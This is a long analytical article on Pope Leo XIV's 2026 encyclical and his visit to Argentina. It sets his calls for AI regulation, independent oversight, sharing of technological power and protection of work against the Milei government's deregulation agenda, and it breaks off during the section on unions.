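# Pope Leo XIV's call for AI regulation and the Milei government's deregulation agenda in Argentina, November 2026

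## The Pope's visit and the two approaches to AI

Pope Leo XIV visited Argentina from 8 to 11 November 2026. He and President Javier Milei's government hold nearly opposite views on artificial intelligence (AI). Leo wants legal rules, independent oversight and a wider distribution of technological power. Milei's government is counting on deregulation to give the country an edge: no advance checks, limited liability for companies, and tax benefits for firms that operate AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The computer scientist Antonio L. Martínez drew this contrast in *El Papa también habla de algoritmos* (2026), a column in the newspaper Perfil on 12 November. He described two philosophies present in the same country for a week, one that sees regulation as a way to steer progress and another that sees any rule as an obstacle.

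Argentine journalists had expected the clash for months. In August, Perfil's *Día 967* (2026) presented the trip as a collision between the Church's social doctrine and Milei's "technocratic capitalism". Five days before the Pope landed, government officials expected him to focus on AI and immigration, according to iProfesional's *Expectativa en el Gobierno por el discurso que dará Leon XIV* (2026).

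### From the encyclical to the visit

Leo had set out his position half a year earlier in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it on 25 May. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on capital and labour.

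On 5 August the Pope's spokesman, Matteo Bruni, announced that Leo would visit Uruguay, Argentina and Peru from 6 to 17 November (*Declaration of the Director of the Holy See Press Office*, 2026). Bruni said the heads of state and Church authorities of the three countries had invited Leo, so Milei was formally one of his hosts. The journey was to be the longest of Leo's papacy so far, according to Rome Reports' *Uruguay, Argentina, and Peru* (2026).

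After two days in Uruguay, Leo landed at Buenos Aires's city airport on the afternoon of Sunday 8 November. InfoVaticana's *León XIV llega a Buenos Aires y es recibido por Milei* (2026) gives the time as 16:33 and notes that this was the first papal visit to Argentina since 1987. That evening Leo addressed politicians, diplomats and civil society groups. On Monday 9 November he met trade unionists, employers and leaders of social movements at the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina (UCA), where he told them that an algorithm cannot replace human discernment, according to La Nación's *Qué dijo el Papa León XIV sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026). He went to the city of Córdoba on 10 November and left for Peru the next day. The Argentine programme also included Luján, whose basilica honours the country's patroness.

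### Leo XIV and the authority of an encyclical

Leo XIV, born Robert Prevost in Chicago, became the first pope from the United States when the cardinals elected him on 8 May 2025. He had lived in Peru for about twenty years, as an Augustinian missionary and later as a bishop. Reuters' *Pope Leo to visit Uruguay, Argentina and Peru in November, Vatican says* (2026) reports that he led the diocese of Chiclayo, in north-west Peru, from 2015 to 2023 and that he is a Peruvian citizen. His first degree was in mathematics.

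Two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, pope from 1878 to 1903, who wrote *Rerum Novarum* in response to the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now faced another such revolution, and that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

People on both sides of the Argentine dispute can find support in *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism. But he also held that a wage is not fair merely because the worker agreed to it, that workers may form associations of their own, and that the state has a particular duty to protect the poor. A libertarian can accept his views on property and socialism but will strongly object to much of the rest.

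An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope. Catholics owe it serious assent, and it ranks above documents that the Vatican's departments issue in their own names. The Vatican had already addressed AI in one of those lesser documents, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025. A commentary on the encyclical, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, argues that the main advance is this change of rank, which makes AI part of the Church's social teaching proper.

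An encyclical has no force in civil law. The Argentine constitution commits the federal government to supporting Catholic worship, but not to following papal teaching on companies or software, so Milei can legally disregard the encyclical. Leo's influence depends on persuasion. Most Argentines still call themselves Catholic, and bishops, trade unions and members of Congress can choose whether to take up his arguments.

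### Catholic social teaching and subsidiarity

Catholic social teaching is the Church's body of doctrine on work, property, the economy and the state. Writers usually date it from *Rerum Novarum*, and later popes have extended it, often on the anniversaries of that letter. Its first principle is the dignity of the human person. In *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina*, Leo XIV (2026) told his audience at UCA that the economy should therefore serve people rather than the reverse, an idea he traced back to Leo XIII. Applied to a new technology, the principle puts the effect on workers and users ahead of the effect on output, though a pope can hold it without opposing growth.

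Subsidiarity is the part of this teaching that bears most directly on regulation. Under this principle, larger bodies, whether states or corporations, should support smaller ones and not take over what they can do for themselves. Pius XI gave it its classic form in 1931, in an encyclical for the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. For example, if parents run a village school's canteen well, the education ministry should not take it over. If they run out of money, the ministry should help them keep it open, even though it belongs to them.

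Critics of big government can therefore cite the principle against a central AI regulator that decides everything from the capital, but it applies equally to a handful of technology companies that take over decisions schools, hospitals or towns could make for themselves. The Vatican document *Antiqua et Nova* had already applied the principle to AI. According to the *Magnifica Humanitas* commentary, the document called for regulatory decisions to be spread across several levels of society. That differs considerably from calling for one powerful state agency.

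### Milei, Sturzenegger and deregulation

Javier Milei is an economist who made his name on television, entered Congress in 2021 and became president on 10 December 2023. He describes himself as an anarcho-capitalist, someone who would in principle replace the state with private property and voluntary contracts. In practice he accepts a minimal state that provides security and courts. He regards taxation as robbery and has called social justice an aberration, arguing that the state can only give to one person what it has taken by force from another. Social justice is a standard term in Catholic social teaching, so his disagreement with Church doctrine is much older than his views on AI.

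When Milei took office, prices had risen by more than 200% in a year. He responded by cutting public spending enough to end the budget deficit, so that the central bank would no longer print money to cover it. Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers' Dignity* (2026) presents Leo's remarks about work in the context of these cuts. The other half of Milei's programme is removing rules on prices, trade, property and business, and he relies on Federico Sturzenegger to do this.

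Sturzenegger, also an economist, ran Argentina's central bank from 2015 to 2018 under the centre-right president Mauricio Macri. He prepared much of the emergency decree with which Milei repealed or amended some 300 rules in December 2023. The decree repealed the law on housing rents, and landlords and tenants have since been free to agree on the length of a lease and the currency of the rent. In July 2024 Milei put him in charge of a new Ministry of Deregulation and State Transformation. Its staff review existing laws, decrees and administrative orders for those that restrict competition, raise costs or have outlived their purpose, and draft repeals or simpler versions. They also merge or close state agencies and cut posts. The government can change many of the lesser rules by decree, but it normally needs Congress to alter an ordinary statute.

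Argentina had few AI-specific rules to repeal, so deregulating AI mostly means not writing new ones. The government has gone further with a bill, now before Congress, that would create a type of company whose operations AI could run.

### Ex ante and ex post regulation

The dispute is largely about when regulation should apply. Ex ante regulation sets requirements, such as licences, tests or impact assessments, that must be met before a product or activity is allowed. Ex post regulation applies only after harm has occurred.

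Most cities regulate restaurants, for example, both ex ante and ex post. Under an ex ante rule, the owner needs a licence and an inspector checks the kitchen before the restaurant opens. Under a purely ex post rule, anyone could open a restaurant immediately, but an owner who poisoned a customer would have to pay damages and might have to close.

The inspection can prevent the poisoning, but it takes time and money from every owner, including those with clean kitchens, and it works only if the inspector knows what a dangerous kitchen looks like. Critics of early AI regulation emphasize that last point, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a new technology will go wrong. Liability after the fact spares careful owners this burden, but it comes too late for the person who fell ill. It also works only if the victim can show who caused the harm and the culprit can pay. Limited liability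 makes payment less likely when a company has little money of its own, because the company's owners can lose what they put into it but do not owe its remaining debts.

*Durante su gira por Argentina, León XIV desplegará su perspectiva* (Lejtman, 2026) quotes Milei's speech to the US Chamber of Commerce, in which he said, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence." He began by saying that his government favours regulating nothing, then allowed that ex post rules might be acceptable, but never ex ante ones. If Milei means it, his position is a little narrower than the "any rule is an obstacle" that Martínez attributes to the government, and the disagreement is then over whether rules after the fact would be enough.

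Leo's language is less technical. In a passage of the encyclical that Lejtman quotes, he calls for "adequate" legal instruments to safeguard justice and contain the distorting effects of technological power. That sentence alone doesn't specify whether the law should act before or after harm occurs, since a law on damages is also a legal instrument. Some of his demands are less flexible. Perfil reports that he urged the states that met in Geneva in November to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and such a ban makes little sense unless it comes before the harm.

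### Milei and the two popes

Leo's predecessor, Francis, was Jorge Bergoglio, a former archbishop of Buenos Aires and the first Argentine pope. Before becoming president, Milei called Francis an imbecile and the representative of the evil one on earth, and accused him of sympathizing with communist dictators. Much of Milei's hostility stemmed from Francis's support for social justice, which Milei considers theft.

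The tone changed once Milei was in office. Francis received him at the Vatican in February 2024, and the two men embraced in front of the cameras. They still disagreed, and that September Francis criticised the Argentine government for spending money on pepper spray to use against protesters instead of on social justice. Francis died in April 2025, having never returned to Argentina in his twelve years as pope. Milei attended the funeral.

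Milei had no such history of insults with Leo, who received him at the Vatican in June 2025, a month after becoming pope. On 8 November 2026 the two talked privately for about 40 minutes at the Casa Rosada, Argentina's presidential palace, according to Cooperativa's *Papa León XIV y Javier Milei se reunieron en la Casa Rosada* (2026). La Nación's *Milei moderó su discurso ante el papa León XIV* (2026) reported that Milei spoke more mildly than usual in his speech before the Pope that evening and said he was glad to see leaders from across the political spectrum.

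Leo XIV (2026), in *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina*, the official text of his speech, thanked the president for his cordial words. He said he had come as a pastor who wished to offer those in public office a word in defence of human dignity, concord and the common good. He also spoke of Francis, whose journey he was making in reverse, from Rome to Buenos Aires. Muñoz (2026), in *León XIV pidió una oportunidad para la unión nacional*, reported that Leo then spoke about the disputed subjects of work, poverty and the challenges of AI while Milei listened.

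## The rules, oversight and sharing of power that the Pope proposes

*Magnifica Humanitas* has 245 numbered paragraphs, and only some concern AI policy. Others cover scripture, the history of Catholic social teaching, schools and war. Leo makes his practical demands mostly in chapter three, on technology and power, and in the part of chapter four on work. In paragraph 106 he asks for strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who accept their responsibility, because he thinks abstract appeals to ethics achieve too little. He calls for a wider distribution of technological power in paragraphs 67, 71, 95 and 107 to 110.

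### Babel, Jerusalem and the common good

Leo frames the letter with two stories from the Bible, which he retells in paragraphs 7 and 8. In the Book of Genesis, the people of Babel start building a tower to reach heaven. They have one language, one technology and one direction, and they want to make a name for themselves. The project ends in confusion and the builders scatter. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jew who serves the Persian king returns to Jerusalem after the exile and finds the walls in ruins. He gives each family a section to rebuild, listens to their concerns and coordinates the work.

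Authority has a place in Leo's model, since Nehemiah had the king's permission and ran the project, but the families built the wall. In paragraph 13 Leo divides the equivalent work today among scientists, entrepreneurs, workers, teachers, legislators, civil society and religious communities. He also uses the two stories to set aside the question of whether to be for or against technology. In paragraph 9 he argues that technology is never neutral in practice, because its designers, funders, regulators and users all shape it. A reader who doesn't share his faith can take most of this as an argument about who gets to decide.

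Leo then turns to the common good. Paragraph 60 uses the definition given by the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met in the 1960s, which is the social conditions that help people, alone or in groups, to reach their fulfilment. He insists that this good is more than the sum of individual interests, and calls it an illusion that everyone can serve it simply by pursuing their own progress. He gives the state the job of balancing particular interests against it. Anyone who denies that such a common good exists, as Milei does, has much less reason to accept the rules Leo derives from it, though some of them, such as compensation for injury, can be justified without that premise.

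Leo's argument on AI relies more on subsidiarity. In paragraph 69 he accepts it as a limit on the state but adds that it gives the state no excuse to withdraw. In paragraph 71 he argues that large technology companies have replaced the state as the highest level in the digital world, setting the terms on which people get access, become visible and even earn a living. A local newspaper, for example, can lose most of its readers when a platform changes its ranking system without giving the newspaper a say. On Leo's reading, a state that requires the platform to explain the change and hear appeals is protecting the smaller body from the larger one.

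The argument for the state to step in is strongest when people cannot avoid a company. If customers can easily switch to a rival, the company has less of the power that worries Leo.

### Legal rules

Before the visit, the Argentine press quoted Leo's call for "adequate" legal instruments. The call comes from paragraph 5 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where the official English is "adequate regulatory tools". Leo wants the law to reflect a change in who drives innovation, because states once directed much of it but the main developers are now private companies, often working across borders and with more resources than many governments. In paragraph 106 he adds that the technology is growing faster than the norms, safeguards and institutions that should govern it.

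Automated systems increasingly help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a public service. If a bank's model turns down a borrower, the borrower has nobody to argue with, and the bank can present the refusal as a neutral calculation even though the model reflects the assumptions of its designers and of the data they used. In paragraph 103, Leo worries that such exclusion looks objective and is therefore hard to contest, and that political responsibility disappears along with sympathy for the person excluded.

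Elsewhere Leo suggests that the law should act both before and after harm occurs. In paragraph 14 he includes assessing human and social impact among the practices he wants. In paragraph 106 he defends rigorous evaluation and, at times, slower adoption of AI. In paragraph 109 he argues that social justice has to shape a technology's design from the start, and in paragraph 179 he asks companies and investors for preventive checks on forced labour and social impact. These proposals are all preventive in spirit, but in paragraph 105 he also asks that people be able to challenge a decision and have the harm put right. A government that offered only liability after the event would therefore meet part of his request.

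Leo places most of the duty on states. In paragraph 72 he asks them, together with transnational institutions, to guarantee fair rules, so that schools, universities, associations and local communities have a voice in decisions about employment, services and data. Developers also have duties, whatever the law requires. In paragraph 111 he asks them directly for transparency and for responsibility towards the communities their systems affect.

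The Pope does not specify in these paragraphs which AI systems need an evaluation, who should carry it out, what result would stop a release, or what penalty a company would face. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lists prohibited practices and high-risk uses and sets fines. After reading the encyclical, one legislator could draft a strict licensing system and another a light duty to publish an impact assessment, and both could claim the Pope's support.

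The most serious objection to this part of his programme is that it would slow innovation. If a hospital has to wait two years for permission to use a better diagnostic tool, the patients it would have helped in that time go without it and never know. Compliance also costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, so heavy rules can protect the companies whose dominance Leo dislikes.

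Leo plainly expected the charge that caution means opposing progress, and he denies it in paragraph 106 of the encyclical. In paragraph 164 he says his criteria make innovation "civilized and humane", and in paragraph 181 he asks for institutions capable of "regulating without stifling, and protecting without taking over". In his address of 21 August to the International Catholic Legislators Network, he told lawmakers that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely" (Vatican, 2026). He also does not treat developers as adversaries. In his speech at the presentation of the encyclical on 25 May, he singled out the AI researcher Chris Olah for thanks and accepted his invitation to "walk together" (Leo XIV, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026).

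These are statements of intent, and a critic could fairly reply that no regulator intends to stifle innovation. Leo has a better answer in paragraph 161, where he points out that the benefits of innovation don't reach most people automatically. During the Covid-19 pandemic, much of the world had poor access to medical advances that already existed. If that is right, the harm from delaying a tool depends on how many people would actually have received it. But he never estimates that harm or addresses the burden on small firms. Whether his rules would slow useful work depends on details he leaves to others.

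### Independent oversight

Leo first argues for oversight on the grounds that AI systems are poorly understood. In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he describes current AI as "cultivated" more than "built": developers set up a framework in which the system grows, without designing each detail, and its internal workings remain largely unknown even to them. This makes it hard to find errors in the results and to say who is to blame. In paragraph 95 he adds a political reason. When a few companies control platforms, data and computing power, that power tends to become opaque and to escape public supervision.

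Much of what Leo asks for doesn't require understanding how a model works internally. In paragraph 105 he defines accountability as the ability to identify who must answer for a decision, have that person justify and monitor it, contest it, and obtain a remedy. A bank can name the manager responsible for a lending model, record its decisions and have a person review appeals, even if nobody can trace the calculation. But where oversight depends on inspecting the model itself, an inspector may not be able to explain a system that its own developers can't, and an official certificate could give the public false confidence.

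He also argues that companies shouldn't oversee themselves, even if they mean well. In paragraph 107, Leo says that "alignment", AI researchers' term for making a system act on human values, is insufficient because somebody has to choose the values. If developers choose them in private, their moral outlook becomes an "invisible infrastructure" for everyone else. He wants the ethical framework to be open to public debate and subject to shared standards of justice.

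Leo would spread the task of oversight widely. In paragraph 71 he lists independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and routes of appeal. In paragraph 108 he wants communities and intermediary organizations, which would include unions, professional bodies and charities, to contribute to supervision. In paragraph 109 he adds that they should be able to make choices and corrections themselves, not just monitor standards that someone else has set. Governments are to provide the legal framework for this.

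His international proposals are much less specific. In paragraph 64 he invites everyone to think of more effective international institutions, and in paragraph 226 he supports the United Nations while conceding that it needs profound reform. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reported that on 30 October he called creating such institutions the most urgent challenge, since the ethical principles are already known. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, but did not propose a particular body, a founding treaty or a source of funding.

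The charge of vagueness is strongest against Leo's call for independent oversight. An overseer needs somebody to appoint it, access to the systems it examines and the power to stop something. A company asked to open its models will object that inspection exposes trade secrets and creates security risks. "Independent" is also ambiguous. Leo clearly means independent of the companies, but an agency that meets that test may still serve the president it answers to. In paragraph 171 he warns that mass data collection allows social control, so he has reason to want an overseer independent of both the companies and the president.

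One reply is that an encyclical sets out principles and leaves legislation to legislators, as *Rerum Novarum* did when Leo XIII called for a just wage without naming a figure. One reason for this, Leo XIV argues in paragraph 153, is that no single model suits every country. The other reply comes from David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, he welcomes the encyclical as a warning that closely follows established principles of international law. If he is right, states already have many of the norms, and the Pope doesn't need to invent them.

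Scheffer's point is persuasive for human rights and the laws of war, where courts and treaties exist. It helps less with the inspection of commercial AI systems, because there is no settled international practice on which Leo's principles could be based. In paragraph 201, Leo also laments that states have weakened the multilateral bodies they already have.

### The distribution of technological power

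Catholic teaching holds that God gave the goods of the earth to the whole human family, a principle called the universal destination of goods. In paragraph 66 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo affirms a right to private property but subordinates it to this principle, and he stresses that this is doctrine, not just theological opinion. In paragraph 67, he extends the principle to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. He argues that if a few owners hold these without adequate sharing, the gap widens between people who can take part in the digital economy and people who can't.

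The Pope argues in paragraph 108 that AI increases the power of those who already have money, expertise and data, and that small groups can then influence what people read and buy, how they vote, and how the economy develops. In paragraph 178 he compares the collection of data from poorer regions with colonialism. For example, he says that whoever holds the medical records of an entire people, perhaps gathered in the name of aid or research, can predict needs and decide before anyone else where medicines and investment will go.

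Leo sums up his response in the verb "to disarm". In paragraph 110 the word has a mostly civilian meaning, though newspapers tend to read it as a reference to weapons. He wants to free AI from a competition to build ever larger models and datasets for commercial or geopolitical dominance, and to discredit the idea that technical power gives its holder a right to govern. He says that disarming AI does not mean rejecting it. In the same paragraph he calls regulation alone insufficient, because regulating a monopoly, even well, would leave it in place.

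The Pope argues that because many people help produce data, it should be treated as a common or shared good, with its ownership regulated and not left entirely to private companies. He also wants universal access to AI and to the education needed to use it. In paragraphs 162 and 164 he supports taxes that fall more heavily on those with greater resources, along with social protection and industrial policy to correct concentrations of wealth. States would have to do most of this, but some of it also depends on whether companies are willing to share and whether schools and community organizations can use what they receive.

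It is unclear how far Leo would go. A government could follow paragraph 108 by giving people the right to move their data to a competitor, putting the data in a public trust, or nationalizing it. Leo asks for creative thinking about how to manage data in common but does not choose among these options. He speaks of "naming the new monopolies of AI", but not of breaking them up. He doesn't discuss compensation for owners who lose exclusive rights.

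An economist will worry that if every successful algorithm becomes shared property, fewer people will finance the next one, because training a leading AI model costs a great deal and investors expect exclusive returns. Leo's text leaves room for an answer. In paragraph 67 he objects to concentration "without adequate forms of sharing and access" but doesn't ask for an end to patents, which already combine a temporary monopoly with eventual public use. Still, the more sharing he demands, the more he needs to explain who would pay for development.

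Sharing can also conflict with safety, because no overseer can control a powerful AI system that anyone can download and modify. Leo wants AI to be both accessible and controllable. He mostly describes access as sharing in AI's benefits, such as medical care and teaching tools, and having a voice in decisions. Access of this kind is compatible with control, but letting everyone have the most capable systems would be hard to reconcile with it.

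### AI and employment

The section on work, paragraphs 148 to 169, contains some of the most specific requests in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Leo begins with the purpose of work, which is to let people develop abilities, form relationships and contribute to their community as well as earn a living. A society that fully replaced lost wages could therefore still harm its members by leaving them idle. In paragraph 149 he accepts financial help for the poor in emergencies, but not as the only response. He thus disagrees with anyone who thinks a guaranteed income would be enough to deal with mass automation.

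The Pope calls the fear of a rapid contraction in jobs legitimate in some contexts, but does not predict how many jobs AI will destroy. He describes two problems he thinks have already arrived. One is inequality, with very high pay for a specialized minority and falling wages for many others. The other is worse work, as employees lose skills, are monitored by automated systems and have to keep pace with a machine. In paragraph 173 he also describes workers AI depends on: people who label data and moderate disturbing content for low pay, and children who crush ore for electronic components.

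In paragraph 153 Leo distinguishes between wealthy societies, which automate quickly and chaotically, and regions where badly paid human labour exists alongside partly adopted technology without real transformation. He therefore wants national and local solutions. A country with a large informal economy can't simply copy protections designed for workers with permanent contracts.

The Pope's main proposals are in paragraph 156, where he says that reacting after jobs have gone is not enough. He wants employers who introduce automation or AI to take verifiable measures to protect jobs, retrain workers and let them take part. Governments should make continuing training available to all, so that individuals don't bear the whole burden of adapting. Companies should include the quality and dignity of work in their measures of success. He returned to the subject in September 2026, when he backed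 six initiatives on AI and work, and again in his November speech at UCA.

Taken literally, the word "every" would require a bakery that buys scheduling software to produce the same plan as a bank that automates a call centre. A sensible legislator would set a threshold, and nothing in Leo's reasoning rules one out. A harder question is whether to protect jobs or the people who hold them. In paragraph 152, Leo makes protecting employment the general rule and condemns systematically sacrificing jobs for greater profit. Many economists would answer that countries have grown richer by letting old jobs disappear while workers moved to new ones, and that freezing existing jobs eventually makes everyone poorer.

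Leo's proposals on training and transitions are compatible with that view, and he welcomes machines that take over dangerous or repetitive tasks. But he rejects the assumption that the new jobs will appear by themselves. In paragraph 158 he objects to making the poor wait for growth to reach them "eventually", and in paragraph 163 he denies that societies can rely solely on the market's invisible hand. The disagreement is partly about evidence, because supervising each transition in advance would be much less urgent if displaced workers quickly found comparable jobs than if they spent years in worse ones, as has happened in some industrial regions.

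### Machines as tools and the question of legal personality

On 30 October 2026, a week before he left for South America, Leo addressed AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, ran the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. In the official text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he said he thought they shared a certain unease that people could see the direction to take but were not doing enough to follow it. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the speech in five points, beginning with the claim that the future of AI depends on human choices. Leo also said that people sometimes have a duty to refuse an application, and that he valued a reliable system above an exceptionally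 powerful one that nobody can predict or control.

The Pope's most important point for Argentina was that "machines are tools, not persons". *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes him as warning that proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood risk "obscuring human responsibility" and leaving injured people to face a "faceless entity". To support the claim that machines are not persons, the Pope relied on paragraph 99 of the encyclical, which says that AI has no body, feels neither joy nor pain and does not know from within what love or responsibility means. He cited no paragraph for his conclusion about legal personhood.

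The conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of an inner life alone. A company feels no joy or pain either, yet the law lets it own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Legislators grant legal personality when they find it useful. Leo's conclusion therefore depends on his argument about responsibility.

Suppose an AI agent that manages deliveries for a shop sends a van on a dangerous route and somebody is hurt. If the agent is only a tool, the injured person makes a claim against the shop or the company that built the agent. If the agent is a legal person, the shop can reply that the claim is against the agent, which owns only what others have chosen to put in its name. That may be almost nothing. The people who designed the agent, profited from it and decided how to use it keep their money and have less reason to be careful next time.

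Supporters of some form of legal status can cite a 2017 European Parliament proposal, which suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, backed by compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. If well funded, such a system might pay a victim sooner than a long dispute over whether the owner, the programmer or the manufacturer was at fault.

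But a legislator can require the company that uses the AI to carry the same insurance, without making the machine a legal person. The victim gets paid, and a human organization is still responsible for what happened. Leo's objection therefore seems sound where legal personhood would protect owners from liability. It applies less to systems that have only a registration number and an insurance policy while their owner remains liable. The Argentine government's bill on automated companies falls somewhere between these cases, because limited companies already limit their owners' liability to victims.

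Leo then warned that a person whose name goes on a list of suspects or into a border-control database risks becoming a mere data point. He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under human oversight that is effective, informed and responsible. Those adjectives matter because an officer who approves hundreds of automated recommendations an hour is formally in charge but has no time to disagree with any of them. Leo anticipates this problem in paragraph 199 of the encyclical, where he insists that speed should never be the overriding reason for an irreversible decision in war.

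### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva conference

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each strike. Leo argues in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that such weapons make war easier to start and less subject to human control. He rules out entrusting lethal or other irreversible decisions to artificial systems, even if a machine could apply moral rules more consistently than a soldier, because he thinks moral judgement requires a conscience and the recognition of another person. He asks for systems whose decisions investigators can reconstruct, human control over lethal force, and an international framework to slow the arms race.

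Defenders of these weapons reply that a machine doesn't panic or seek revenge and might therefore kill fewer civilians. Leo doesn't really dispute that this could happen in a given battle. He worries that, over time, leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers will find it easier to choose force. He is also concerned about blame, because a targeting program can't stand trial for an unlawful strike, as a commander who ordered it could.

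In the October address he went beyond calling for human control and encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards a ban. The meeting was the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. As Silverman noted, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, had already appealed in August for states to begin negotiating a binding agreement at the conference.

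Support was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count halfway through the conference. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a large majority cannot outvote the rest. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the reluctant states included the United States and Russia, which have the technology.

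On 21 November, ten days after Leo left Argentina, the governments agreed to hold talks aimed at regulating these weapons by 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, had weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also described the agreement as falling short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

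Leo had asked for steps towards a ban, and the talks are arguably one. They don't prohibit anything yet, so armies can keep developing the weapons. His influence on the result is hard to judge, since many governments, the UN and the Red Cross wanted binding rules anyway. If the new talks follow the convention's usual practice, any state that resisted a treaty in November will be able to block one in 2028.

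## What the Pope said in Buenos Aires about AI and work

On the afternoon of 9 November 2026, the day after meeting Milei, Leo spoke at UCA to employers, workers and workers' representatives. The speech dealt at least as much with unemployment, profit and people without a formal job as with AI.

El Litoral's *El papa León XIV ante el mundo del trabajo* (2026) put the audience at about 1,000, including employers from large and small companies, while Diario Junio's *En la UCA, León XIV reivindicó la justicia social* (2026) put it at more than 700. The hall was full over an hour before the Pope arrived, according to Lejtman's *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA* (2026), and at one point the audience sang a well-known folk song, *Zamba para olvidarte*.

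Leo first listened to testimonies from people ranging from a businessman to a *cartonera* (SanJuan8, *El Papa sobre la IA*). *Cartoneros* make a living by collecting cardboard and other recyclable waste from the streets. Verónica San Martín described how they had organised to win rights (Canales, 2026, *León XIV*). A Guaraní teacher from Pichanal, in northern Argentina, also spoke (Moreno, 2026, *El Papa habló del “drama” del desempleo, reivindicó la justicia social*).

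### Work and human dignity

Leo began by quoting *Laborem Exercens*, the 1981 encyclical on work in which John Paul II argued that people share in God's creation through what they do. From this Leo concluded that work "is not an instrument of conflict" but helps to build society through everyone's contribution. Perfil's *El discurso completo del Papa ante empresarios* (2026) gives this opening in Spanish. Leo added that the belief still holds however much the structure of work changes, and referred his listeners to paragraph 150 of his own encyclical.

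He then turned to economic power, saying that where the dominance of a few is "la ley", work becomes exploitation and workers count only for their efficiency. The Spanish phrase means "the law", which in Argentina could sound like a comment on legislation. The official Italian text has "la norma" (the norm), so he was more likely describing a general condition than a statute. He also warned against calling something progress if it makes some people better off by damaging ecosystems or shifting the burden onto vulnerable communities.

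He contrasted this with the dignity of the person, describing the human being as the author, centre and purpose of economic life. He repeated his line about an economy that serves people, which he had used with politicians the evening before, and admitted it might seem theoretical.

Leo applied this principle to unemployment, which he called "an authentic drama" for those who suffer it. In the Vatican News report carried by El Pregonero's *León XIV* (2026), he said that taking away a person's work not only denies them an income but also gravely wounds their dignity, destroys their ability to contribute to society and pushes them into exclusion.

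On this view, as in the encyclical, replacing lost wages would not fully make up for mass automation. An economist might answer that many jobs are dull or degrading and that people with a secure income could find better ways to contribute. Leo's argument partly allows for this, because he also counts unpaid activity as work. At UCA he praised people who keep house and those who look after children without pay in the poorest neighbourhoods.

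### Employers, property and profit

Leo praised entrepreneurs for creating jobs with their capital, acknowledged that they often risk what they own, and called business "a noble task". Milei has also praised business leaders, telling them at Davos in January 2024 that they were heroes and social benefactors.

But Leo said business is noble only if it follows the principle that property and capital have a social function, meaning that owners hold them partly for the benefit of others. When profit becomes the only measure of success, he said, a company loses its humanity and turns into a "structure of sin" that excludes people. The term comes from John Paul II, who used it for institutions and habits that lead people to do wrong even when no individual intends much harm. Argentina's 1949 constitution, adopted under Juan Perón, included the social function of property, and the military government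 that overthrew him annulled that constitution in 1956.

Leo asked employers for "ethical investment" that prioritizes the environment and dignified work, according to NoticiasNet's *León XIV alertó sobre los riesgos de la IA en el trabajo* (2026). Employers could do this without waiting for a law, and Leo did not question private ownership itself. His example was Enrique Shaw, an Argentine businessman who helped found UCA and whom the Church is considering for sainthood.

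Leo had also written mainly about Shaw in *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants* (2025), sent to the Argentine Industrial Conference held in Buenos Aires on 13 November 2025. He wrote that Shaw paid fair wages, encouraged training, cared for his workers' health and helped their families. Shaw regarded profit as important for keeping a humane company going, but not as an absolute. At UCA, Leo repeated almost word for word one of the message's main lines, that industry should be a community of people who grow together and not only a means of producing goods or accumulating capital.

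Leo's 2025 message does not mention AI. In it, he asks for an "innovative, competitive and, above all, humane industry" and argues that economic efficiency and faithfulness to the Gospel can go together. He had therefore already warned Argentine business about profit six months before the encyclical, and he would presumably have repeated the warning in 2026 even if Milei had no AI policy. Shaw's example shows what a willing employer can do, but it is little help to a humane company whose competitor cuts staff, lowers prices and takes its customers.

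### Unions and informal workers

Canales's headline, in a Spanish magazine for Catholic workers, quotes Leo as calling the union "an indispensable institution". El Pregonero reports a longer version of the sentence, in which Leo said that unions are indispensable when they defend people who have no voice and when they resist the treatment of labour as a commodity. This condition gave him a standard for judging the unions in the room, and he immediately applied it.

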